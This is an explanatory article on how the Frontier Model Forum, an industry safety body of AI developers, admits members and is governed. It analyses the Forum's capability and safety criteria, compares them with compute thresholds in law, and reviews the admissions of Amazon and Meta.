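# Who may join an industry safety forum for frontier AI developers, and how such a forum is governed

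## What an industry safety forum is and how the Frontier Model Forum began

An industry safety forum is a body that competing companies set up, fund and run to work together on the safety of their products. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, runs a channel where members warn each other about attacks, and funds some outside research. It has no legal powers and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

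"Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, those that can write software, answer questions in biology and draft a contract without separate training for each task. The models that qualify change as each new generation overtakes an older one. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the EU and some US states have tried to define the term by the amount of computation that goes into a model. The Forum uses its own definition when it admits members, comparing a model with those already in wide use for at least a year. A frontier developer is a company that builds frontier models. There are few of them, because the work takes enormous computing power and scarce specialists, and they compete for the same customers and engineers.

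### Why rivals would cooperate

Some dangers affect all of these companies at once. A jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, may work on several companies' models, but the company that discovers it may be the only one that knows. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share such information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the agreement covers weaknesses in the models (jailbreaks, poisoned training data), threats from people trying to access them without authorisation, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

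The members' motives for cooperating are mixed, as their response to adversarial distillation shows. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it is adversarial when done at industrial scale and against the stronger model's terms of service. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies began sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the Forum's executive director argued that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so anyone can misuse the copy once its maker releases it openly (Meserole, 2026). Distillation also lets a competitor reproduce an expensive product cheaply. Detecting it therefore serves both safety and revenue,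 and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive drives the cooperation.

Common test methods are another reason for such a forum. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has to choose the tasks, decide what score should trigger extra safeguards, and settle who may see the results. If each company makes these choices privately, nobody can compare them. The Forum has therefore published a classification of biological safety tests (December 2024), a three-tier scheme for which results to make public, share with trusted experts or keep private (March 2025), and a paper on when a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards (May 2025). A research fund that the Forum supports also helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with images that measures how well a model can help with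 practical problems in virus research.

A company that adopts a demanding test on its own risks delaying its product while its rivals ship theirs. A shared method reduces that risk, but only if the rivals use it. However, six companies that measure the same things can all miss the same problem.

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. One, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that four of the seven launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later, and thought that this lent weight to the commitments. On that reading, the four companies fulfilled this pledge by launching the Forum.

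When the Forum launched, an interviewee told Fortune they worried that the industry would in effect help write lax policies, and said it was up to policymakers, not the companies, to prevent this (Confino, 2023). The Forum has a policy against lobbying, which Meserole cited when he declined to recommend specific policy measures to the subcommittee. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five formal comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, on subjects ranging from the national AI Action Plan to the security of AI agents. A body that advises on how to measure a risk has some influence over how a government regulates it, even if it does not lobby.

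It is harder to establish whether the founders also hoped to prevent regulation. If they did, they failed in the EU, California and New York, which have all since legislated on frontier models. The US federal government has left the industry more freedom. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The summary also cites a person who had been involved in the Forum's work and doubted that founding such organisations solves much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up a new institution. This is one anonymous opinion, but it is a fair warning against treating a forum's existence as evidence of safety.

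### Forums, standards bodies and self-regulators

Joint industry bodies differ most in what they can do to a member that goes its own way.

A forum that shares knowledge has little power over its members. It convenes experts, circulates warnings and publishes advice, but a member that ignores the advice remains a member. The Frontier Model Forum is this kind of forum. Its membership page lists conditions for entry but no penalty for breaking them afterwards. Members of such a forum stay mostly because they value access to its discussions.

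A standards body writes specifications exact enough that two laboratories following them would run the same test in the same way. It does not punish a company that ignores them, but a customer can refuse to buy a product that does not conform, and a legislator can write the specification into law. One example is the Appia Foundation, a body for shared technical standards in AI that appeared in 2026. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the foundation's intended product as a shared technical language that would let national and international institutions trust each other's work.

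A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its own industry, checks whether its members follow them, and punishes those that do not. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Expulsion is a serious penalty because most firms must belong to FINRA to sell securities to the public. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies were planning the authority in September 2026 and had modelled it on FINRA.

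In practice these activities influence each other. The Forum's own mission includes supporting the development of standards, and a regulator can make voluntary advice binding. The distinction between a forum and a self-regulator still matters a great deal for membership. A forum can turn companies away and still be useful, because those outside lose some useful information while those inside can speak more freely. A self-regulator fails at its job if it leaves out the most reckless company, so a demanding entry test that suits a forum could make a self-regulator ineffective.

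### From four members to six

The founders announced the Forum in a joint statement on July 26, 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) and Google's *Frontier Model Forum* carry the same text, which describes "an industry body focused on ensuring safe and responsible development of frontier AI models". The founders invited other developers to join if they met the membership criteria. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the White House commitments but were not among the founders, and GovAI could not say at the time whether they would join.

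On October 25, 2023, the four companies named Chris Meserole as the Forum's first executive director. He had run the programme on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. The announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), also introduced the AI Safety Fund, which had more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors to support independent researchers. At the same time, the Forum released its first technical paper, on red teaming, the practice of deliberately probing an AI system for harmful behaviour. The paper gave the companies a single definition of the term, which they had all been using.

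Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on May 20, 2024. When it announced their entry, the Forum explained that both had to show that they were working towards frontier models or already deploying them, and that they had a record of building safety measures into development. They were two of the three missing signatories, and the third, Inflection, never joined.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership did not change in the two years after Amazon and Meta joined. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Meserole named the same six to the House subcommittee on June 4, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI is not a member, although Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of AI news, lists Musk among the heads of the four leading AI laboratories. The membership page gives an e-mail address for inquiries but no record of applications or refusals,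 so it is not clear whether xAI ever asked to join.

### What the Forum is for

On its website in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum gives itself three mandates:

1. to identify best practices for frontier AI safety and security, and to support the development of standards;
2. to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security;
3. to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information about frontier AI safety and security.

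The Frontier Model Forum focuses on significant risks to public safety and security, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

This is narrower than what the founders announced in 2023. The last of their four objectives was to support uses of AI against society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, and it is no longer on the list. The founders also spoke of safety practices for "a wide range of potential risks", while the Forum now gives priority to severe attacks, mostly physical or digital. Its publications fit the narrower description. Of the 18 issue briefs on its publications page up to July 2026, five deal specifically with biology, and others cover hacking, the security of AI agents and distillation.

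The Forum does some work outside this focus. Its information-sharing agreement also covers model autonomy, meaning what an AI system might do without a malicious user behind it, and in January 2026 the Forum published a brief on whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Even so, a company whose main concern is discrimination, fraud or job losses will find little in the Forum's work. The narrow focus probably made cooperation easier, since no member has a commercial interest in helping anyone build a biological weapon, whereas rules on everyday harms would restrict products that the members sell.

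### What the founders promised in 2023

The launch statement also set out how the founders meant to build the organisation. They said that they would establish "key institutional arrangements", and the promises come to this:

- **Charter:** a founding document for the Forum, over the coming months.
- **Governance:** arrangements for running the Forum, in the same period.
- **Funding:** arrangements for paying for it, again in the same period.
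- **Executive board:** a board that would lead this work together with a working group.
- **Advisory board:** a group with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" that would help to guide the Forum's strategy and priorities, also over the coming months.
- **Consultation:** talks within weeks, in which governments and civil society groups could comment on the Forum's design and discuss how they might work with it.

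The statement leaves the founders a good deal of discretion. They committed to establishing a charter but not to publishing it. They did not specify how many seats either board would have, how members would be chosen, or what would happen if the advisory board and the member companies disagreed. They planned to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design, but the four companies had already set its objectives, membership criteria and first-year priorities in the same statement.

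The founders also promised, among other things, a public library of tests for frontier models and a secure way for companies and governments to share information about risks. Members signed their information-sharing agreement twenty months after the launch. The October 2023 announcement repeated the promise of an advisory board almost word for word, again with the timing "over the coming months".

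## The capability test: which companies count as frontier developers

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can build or run frontier AI models. The founders' joint statement (Anthropic, 2023) defined these as large, versatile models with abilities beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models". By September 2024 the Forum had put a different definition on its website. The Forum still uses that definition, under which a frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, based on "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a high-risk capability assessment measures how far a model could help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon.

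Almost no company could meet the 2023 wording if it is read literally, because it required a model better than the best models in existence. The four founders could not all have had one unless each led in a different skill. The Frontier Model Forum says it made the newer definition "intentionally more expansive" than the current state of the art to include more organisations that can contribute to its work. There is also a good safety argument for the change, since a model that matches last year's best can still do whatever worried developers last year, and its maker can learn about safeguards from other developers. It is unclear whether the Forum changed the wording before or after it admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did so with those companies in mind.

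### The twelve-month rule

Suppose that every model *m* has a single score *S(m)* and a date *D(m)* on which it became widely available. At time *t*, counted in months, a model *x* is a frontier model if

$$S(x) > \max \{\, S(m) : m \neq x,\ D(m) \le t - 12 \,\}$$

The test is whether *x* scores higher than every other model that has been out for a year or more. Younger models do not count, however good they are.

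In an invented example, Model A has been out for 14 months and scores 62, and Model B has been out for 5 months and scores 80. An applicant's model scores 65.

| Time | Models out for 12 months or more | Score to beat | Applicant's model at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | A | 62 | Frontier model |
| In 6 months | A | 62 | Frontier model |
| In 7 months | A and B | 80 | No longer a frontier model |

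The applicant's model passes even though it is 15 points behind the best one on the market. Seven months later it fails, although nobody has released anything new. Under the 2023 wording it would have failed from the start, because it would have had to score above 80.

Model B remains a frontier model after it has been out for a year, because the definition compares a model only with *other* models. It keeps that status until a better model has been out for a year. So if a model is the best available when it is released and a better one comes out *k* months later, it counts as a frontier model for *k* + 12 months.

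How far behind a company can be and still pass depends on how fast the field moves. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Nothing shows that the Forum uses it, but its scores can illustrate the formula. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that rate, allowing a 12-month lag lowers the bar by about 14 points.

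The gap at the end of 2026 is probably wider. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scores 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It is now just over a year old, so an applicant in early December 2026 would have to beat at least 154. Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179 on the company's in-house version of the index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic had just published. The two versions differ, and Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration. But both versions gave OpenAI's o3 similar scores, 147 and 149, which is close enough for a rough comparison. On that basis, the best released model is about 25 points above the bar.

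That bar will jump by June 2027. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored about 170 on Anthropic's version, so the score to beat will be at least that. A company that applied to the Forum today with a model at 160 would have about six months before the model fell below the bar. Because the Forum's window is a fixed number of months, the test becomes more lenient when progress speeds up, allowing companies to trail the leading model by more points.

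### What the published rules leave open

The formula requires a single score, but models have dozens, and neither the definition nor the membership page names a benchmark. The choice matters because benchmarks become less able to distinguish models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. On a test like this, a much better model may only tie with one from the previous year, and a trivial difference could decide whether a company qualifies.

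Newer tests have problems too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An index that combines many benchmarks would reduce dependence on any one of them, but somebody still has to choose which ones to include.

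The high-risk assessments raise a different difficulty because an applicant may not know what score it has to beat. A Frontier Model Forum technical report describes one kind of assessment, a threat simulation. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. This is much slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and the result depends on who the novices are and whether the testers have switched off the model's safeguards. Some of these results also stay private for good reasons.

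The definition joins benchmarks and high-risk assessments with "or", which suggests that either is enough. It is less clear whether the best score on a single benchmark is enough. "A range" of benchmarks implies more than one, but the Forum has not specified a number, a majority or an average. The choice can reverse the outcome, because averaging favours all-round models, while requiring a best score favours specialists. Suppose that only two older models count. One scores 70 in coding and 50 in mathematics, and the other scores 50 in coding and 70 in mathematics. An applicant that scores 65 in both qualifies on its average, since the older models each average 60, but fails if the Forum requires the best score on at least one benchmark.

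"Widely deployed" has no published definition either. A model clearly becomes widely deployed when a company opens it to the public. The date is less clear for a model that only selected customers can use, or for one that its maker first offers as a preview and improves several times under the same name. Models that a company uses only internally seem to fall outside the comparison, so they would not raise the threshold for other companies. Anthropic had three of them in the second half of 2026, and according to 机器之心 the newest, from November, scored 186, about seven points above Fable 5.2. Yet the definition does not require the applicant's own model to be on the market, so a company could perhaps qualify with a model that no outsider has used. The definition also does not cover withdrawn models. If a company retires the model that sets the threshold, the Forum could keep counting its score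 or let the threshold fall.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership page does not mention a later test for members that fall behind. Another of its criteria suggests that it does not intend to remove members quickly. A firm must commit to supporting the Forum financially for at least three years, which would be odd if it could lose its place after seven months.

Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. Two years later, Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) judged that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model. In September 2026, Meta presented Muse Wonder as its first frontier model, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026). Neither Second Thoughts nor Meta was applying the Forum's definition. A model can be a year behind the leaders and still pass, so Meta may well have met the test all along. But if Meta's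 description is right in the ordinary sense of "frontier", the company belonged to a forum of frontier developers for more than two years before it had a frontier model. That does little harm in a body that shares knowledge.

### Proven ability to "develop or deploy at scale"

The definition covers models, so a separate criterion applies it to companies. A firm has to show that it has the skills and the means to "develop or deploy at scale" such models. In 2023 the founders opened membership to organisations that "develop *and* deploy" them. The newer page has "or" in the criterion, but its introduction still has "develop and deploy" in describing the clear ability a firm needs.

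Read literally, the test lets a company qualify on expertise and resources before it has finished a frontier model. When Amazon and Meta joined, working towards frontier models was enough. A company also does not automatically fail when its latest model stops counting as a frontier model under the twelve-month rule, because it may still have the staff and data centres to build another.

The "or" determines whether cloud companies qualify. A company that rents out computing power and runs another developer's frontier model for thousands of business customers deploys at scale, even if it has never trained a model of that quality. The 2023 wording would have excluded it. One reason to include it is that it sees things the developer may not, such as who is using the model and for what.

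Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, meet the capability criterion through development alone, even though other people do much of the deploying. They may have more trouble with the safety criteria, which require a review process that can delay or suspend deployment, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

Most models from Chinese laboratories are open-weight, and the best of them would probably pass the capability test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind the United States. A laboratory that far behind has a model roughly as good as the best American one from six or seven months ago, which beats anything that is a year old. The same analysis estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American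 ones closely through distillation, copying proven methods, reading published research and sometimes spying. They would then just miss the Forum's window.

So whether they meet the Forum's test may depend on an activity that the Forum's members are trying to stop. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The membership criteria have no rule on nationality or on how a company's model gained its abilities. Even so, the current members seem unlikely to invite DeepSeek to meetings about detecting its activity.

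A simpler obstacle for start-ups is money. Second Thoughts put the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much, including Meta and xAI. The twelve-month lag helps a little, because reaching last year's level costs less than reaching this year's. A small company could also beat the year-old record by further training someone else's open-weight model, but the Forum also has published nothing on whether that company would then have "developed" a frontier model. Start-ups with specialised models, such as those for protein design, do not qualify at any size, because the definition covers only general-purpose models.

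### Fixed thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want to single out the same companies have mostly set a numerical threshold in advance, usually for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting duty at 10²⁶, ten times as many. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the figure remains in state law. Rijo, writing in October 2026, still gives 10²⁵ for the EU and 10²⁶ for California and New York.

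California's law, SB 53, adds a revenue test. As enacted in 2025, it treats any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. Revenue is a crude measure of risk, since a model's danger does not depend on its maker's sales, but the test spares small firms the cost of compliance, and accountants can check revenue.

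At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order uses its own category, "covered frontier models". Two representatives also introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the summer of 2026. Its full licensing scheme would apply only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's weekly AI news commentary, *AI #179 Part 2*.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains why regulators like to count the operations used in training. Compute tracks risk reasonably well, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and developers can estimate it before training begins. Under the Forum's test, a company cannot know beforehand whether its model will qualify, because that depends on what its rivals released a year earlier and how well those models score.

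The main worry about a fixed compute threshold used to be that it would catch too many companies. The 2024 paper estimated that training compute was growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run took 10²⁵ operations would reach 10²⁶ in about 20 months, and ordinary models would soon cross a threshold meant for exceptional ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised the opposite concern, that such a threshold could miss companies it should cover. Most AI laws assumed that progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Caputo pointed to growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were instead getting improvements from "reasoning" at the time of use, which a threshold on training compute does not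 measure.

### Kaplan's finding and what it does to a compute test

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories should agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without a single run above 10²⁶, even if it did not slow its own research.

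Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on the same day that many of the models had used far less. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. So the totals are not low because that stage was left out.

The statement covers only most Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, as a commenter in the same LessWrong thread noted. It is also one company's account of itself, and other frontier developers may be well above the line. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he has no access to their figures, which they keep secret. The finding is not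 a complete surprise, because early in 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that it expected future models to be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Even with these reservations, the disclosure badly weakens a test at 10²⁶, though the effect depends on whether a law applies the test to companies or to models. If one training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, Anthropic is probably covered as long as its largest model exceeds it. Duties that apply to each model, such as a report at release, would still miss most of the year's Claude models. A rival that never trained anything above 10²⁶ would not be covered at all, though its models might be as good. McCandlish said that reliance on the threshold had left an incident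 involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

Caputo was therefore right that compute would become a poor guide, though pretraining still improves models. According to Anthropic's figures, its models improved faster at that stage in 2026 than in the previous two years, because the company gets more out of each computing operation.

Anthropic's own remedy is to lower the compute threshold. Since June 2026 it has proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab with little revenue. McCandlish accepts that the lower threshold would probably cover more Claude models than models from most other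 developers. But the new threshold would be only ten times lower, and if algorithms keep improving, equally capable models will fall below it too. Anthropic expects this, and proposes a yearly review and an eventual move to thresholds based on capability.

That would bring the law closer to the Forum's approach, which does not count operations at all. The choice of measure also changes how models compare in Kaplan's data. Pachocki favours pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, but on Anthropic's version of the capability index o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model on the index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279 while their index scores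 rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan raises two further objections to loss, according to 机器之心. A cap on pretraining alone could push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for a good loss figure. To make a model do badly on a broad capability index, they would have to sell a worse product or lie. This second objection applies to a regulator, because the companies it covers would like to appear weaker than they are. An applicant to the Forum instead wants a high score, and there are easy ways to get one, such as training on questions that resemble the test or reporting only the benchmarks on which its model wins. The Forum has not published who runs the tests for an application, or whether it accepts the applicant's own numbers.

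## The safety record and commitments a member must show

A company that passes the capability test must also show a record on safety. The July 2023 launch statement from OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum's three other founding companies required a "strong commitment to frontier model safety", which almost any AI company would say it has. The Forum later replaced that phrase with three conditions on a firm's safety record and one on its contribution to the Forum. Its December 2025 annual report repeats them in shorter form, and the full wording was unchanged in April 2026.

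The Forum has not published a standard of proof for any of the four. The ordinary meaning of the words still gives a fair idea of what a strong application would contain and how little might be enough for admission.

### Public acknowledgement and published guidelines

A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose "both public safety and societal risks", and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. A risk section in every model's documentation would be good evidence of the acknowledgement if it covered biological weapons as well as matters such as fraud or discrimination. Because it includes societal risks, the acknowledgement is broader than the Forum's own work, which concentrates on severe attacks.

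The best evidence that a developer has guidelines is a safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A firm could also offer a page of general AI principles, a usage policy for customers, or its signature on someone else's pledge. Signatures already earn some credit in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which independent experts graded nine AI companies on their safety practices. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no framework but gained a little in the grading of frameworks for having signed safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

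The reviewers found that companies rarely give numerical thresholds in their published frameworks, so an outsider cannot tell which test result would trigger stronger safeguards. The Institute recommended measurable thresholds to all four Forum members it graded.

### A review that can stop a release

A member must also provide evidence that it assesses its models throughout their lifecycle, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The most persuasive evidence is a real case, such as Anthropic's 2026 decision to restrict its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor to the public in June 2026. An applicant without such a case could instead show its rules on who reviews a model, at what points, and whether executives can overrule the reviewers to meet a launch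 date.

An applicant could also submit a flow chart that includes a committee. The phrase "may lead to" is weak, because nearly any company's management can delay a product. The Future of Life Institute reported that, among the members, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could halt a deployment independently of executives. One reviewer criticised Meta's framework for giving the board no power over deployment. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after broad internal use, which is hard to reconcile with a review "throughout" the lifecycle. All three companies would probably still meet the requirement as the Forum words it.

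Members' promises have weakened since they joined. According to the Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model neared a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. A company that would delay a model only if its rivals did too can still say that its review "may" lead to a delay.

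The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, sets a more demanding standard than the Forum does. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories agreed to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. If they keep these promises, they will have much better evidence that their review works than the Forum requires. The accord is voluntary. Forum members Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed it, as did two non-members, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which are Forum members, were not among the six.

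### Outside evaluators and studies of society

The third safety condition is that the firm must show it supports research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's impact on society. For evaluations, strong evidence would be an agreement that gives outside testers access before release, enough time to work, and the right to publish their findings. A bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) would be weak evidence, as would a contract with a consultancy whose name and findings stay private.

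Some members do not disclose which outside parties evaluate risks for them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI named their outside evaluators, while Google and Meta did not. Microsoft declined to take part. None of this breaks the Forum's rule, under which a firm must provide evidence but need not publish it.

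The Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, and considered this a limit on the testers' independence. Payment alone seems a poor reason to discount an evaluation, since companies pay their financial auditors too. It matters more whether the evaluator can publish an unwelcome result without losing access to the next model.

Support for studies of society is easier to imitate. Anthropic has analysed a million conversations with its Claude models and the economic tasks people use them for, and Wan and colleagues consider it a leader in this kind of disclosure. But Anthropic was studying its own product, and an independent study would need outsiders who choose the question and can see the data. The Forum's founders can point to the AI Safety Fund, but the Frontier Model Forum says the fund's grants go to biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI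 agents, deceptive behaviour in models and synthetic content, and only the last comes close to studying society. Amazon and Meta are not on the list of the fund's supporters, so they would have needed other evidence.

### Workshops and three years of support

Finally, a member commits to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to supporting its safety efforts financially for at least three years. At admission, the Forum can hardly have more evidence of this commitment than a signature, though it can check later whether the member has paid.

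Participation is harder to judge. One company may send a biologist with unpublished test results to a working group, while another may send a policy officer who takes notes. The Forum has not published a minimum contribution or a record of what each member contributes. It has a decent reason to withhold the record, which could reveal which company had found which weakness. The three-year term at least discourages a firm from joining shortly before a difficult hearing and leaving afterwards. If the term began on the day of admission, Amazon and Meta are committed until May 2027.

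### How the Forum admits a company

A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum writes to an email address on the membership page, and the Forum decides. The Forum has not published an application form, a scoring scale, a deadline for its answer, a right of appeal, a renewal test or a rule on expulsion. Its publications list contains no admission rules.

The Frontier Model Forum has not made public who decides on applications either. Its *Our mission* page describes an operating board of member representatives that oversees the organisation, so the board may well vote on applicants. If it does, applicants have to show their internal safety reviews to competitors, who then decide whether to admit them, and that raises questions under competition law. Screening by the Forum's own staff would reduce the problem, but the Forum has not described such an arrangement.

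Informal admission has some advantages in a forum of six members. There are few plausible candidates, and a points system would encourage firms to collect points. People who know the field can look at a company's whole record and notice when an impressive framework isn't backed by practice. But a rejected company might never learn what to fix, and outsiders could not tell whether the members had rejected it for carelessness or to keep out a rival.

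The lack of a renewal test probably matters more. Under the published rules, a firm has to meet the safety conditions only once, when it joins, and the weakened pause pledges had no visible effect on any firm's membership.

### Amazon and Meta in May 2024

Amazon and Meta are the only companies known to have gone through admission to the Frontier Model Forum. When the Forum admitted them, it did not list the documents that had persuaded it of their safety record. In quotations for the announcement, Nick Clegg of Meta spoke of transparency and an open AI ecosystem, and David Zapolsky of Amazon spoke of secure and reliable products. Neither described a review process or a model that his company had held back.

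In July 2023, Amazon and Meta made commitments to the White House that included testing models before release and reporting the models' abilities and limits. On May 21, 2024, the day after they joined the Forum, they were among the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (Besley, 2024) reported. The main pledge was to produce safety frameworks, and Amazon and Meta published theirs in February 2025. The Forum therefore admitted them about nine months before either had the document that best fits its condition on guidelines, so it must have accepted something less specific.

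Outside assessments of Amazon and Meta from around the time they joined the Forum disagree, partly because they measured different things. In the first transparency index, from October 2023, Amazon scored 12 out of 100 and Meta scored highest. Amazon rose to about 41 in the next edition, published the month they joined. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what 16 signatories had disclosed by the end of 2024 against 30 indicators. Amazon and Meta each met 66.7% of them, below the four founders but above all ten companies outside the Forum. The Future of Life Institute's first index, also from late 2024, did not include Amazon. Meta failed and ranked last of the six companies assessed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the online forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment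 Report 2024*.

Meta's record since then is mixed. By 2026 the Institute's reviewers credited it with strong threat modelling (working out in detail how someone could cause harm with a model) and with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops a former employee from criticising the company. Its score on the transparency index roughly halved in 2025, falling by 29 points. Part of the fall is explained by changes to the index, since Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of their questions and tightened others, but Amazon faced the same new questions and lost only two points.

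### An invented applicant

Larkfield is an imaginary company with 400 employees that publishes the weights of all its models and earns its money from hosting and support. Its newest model passes the capability test.

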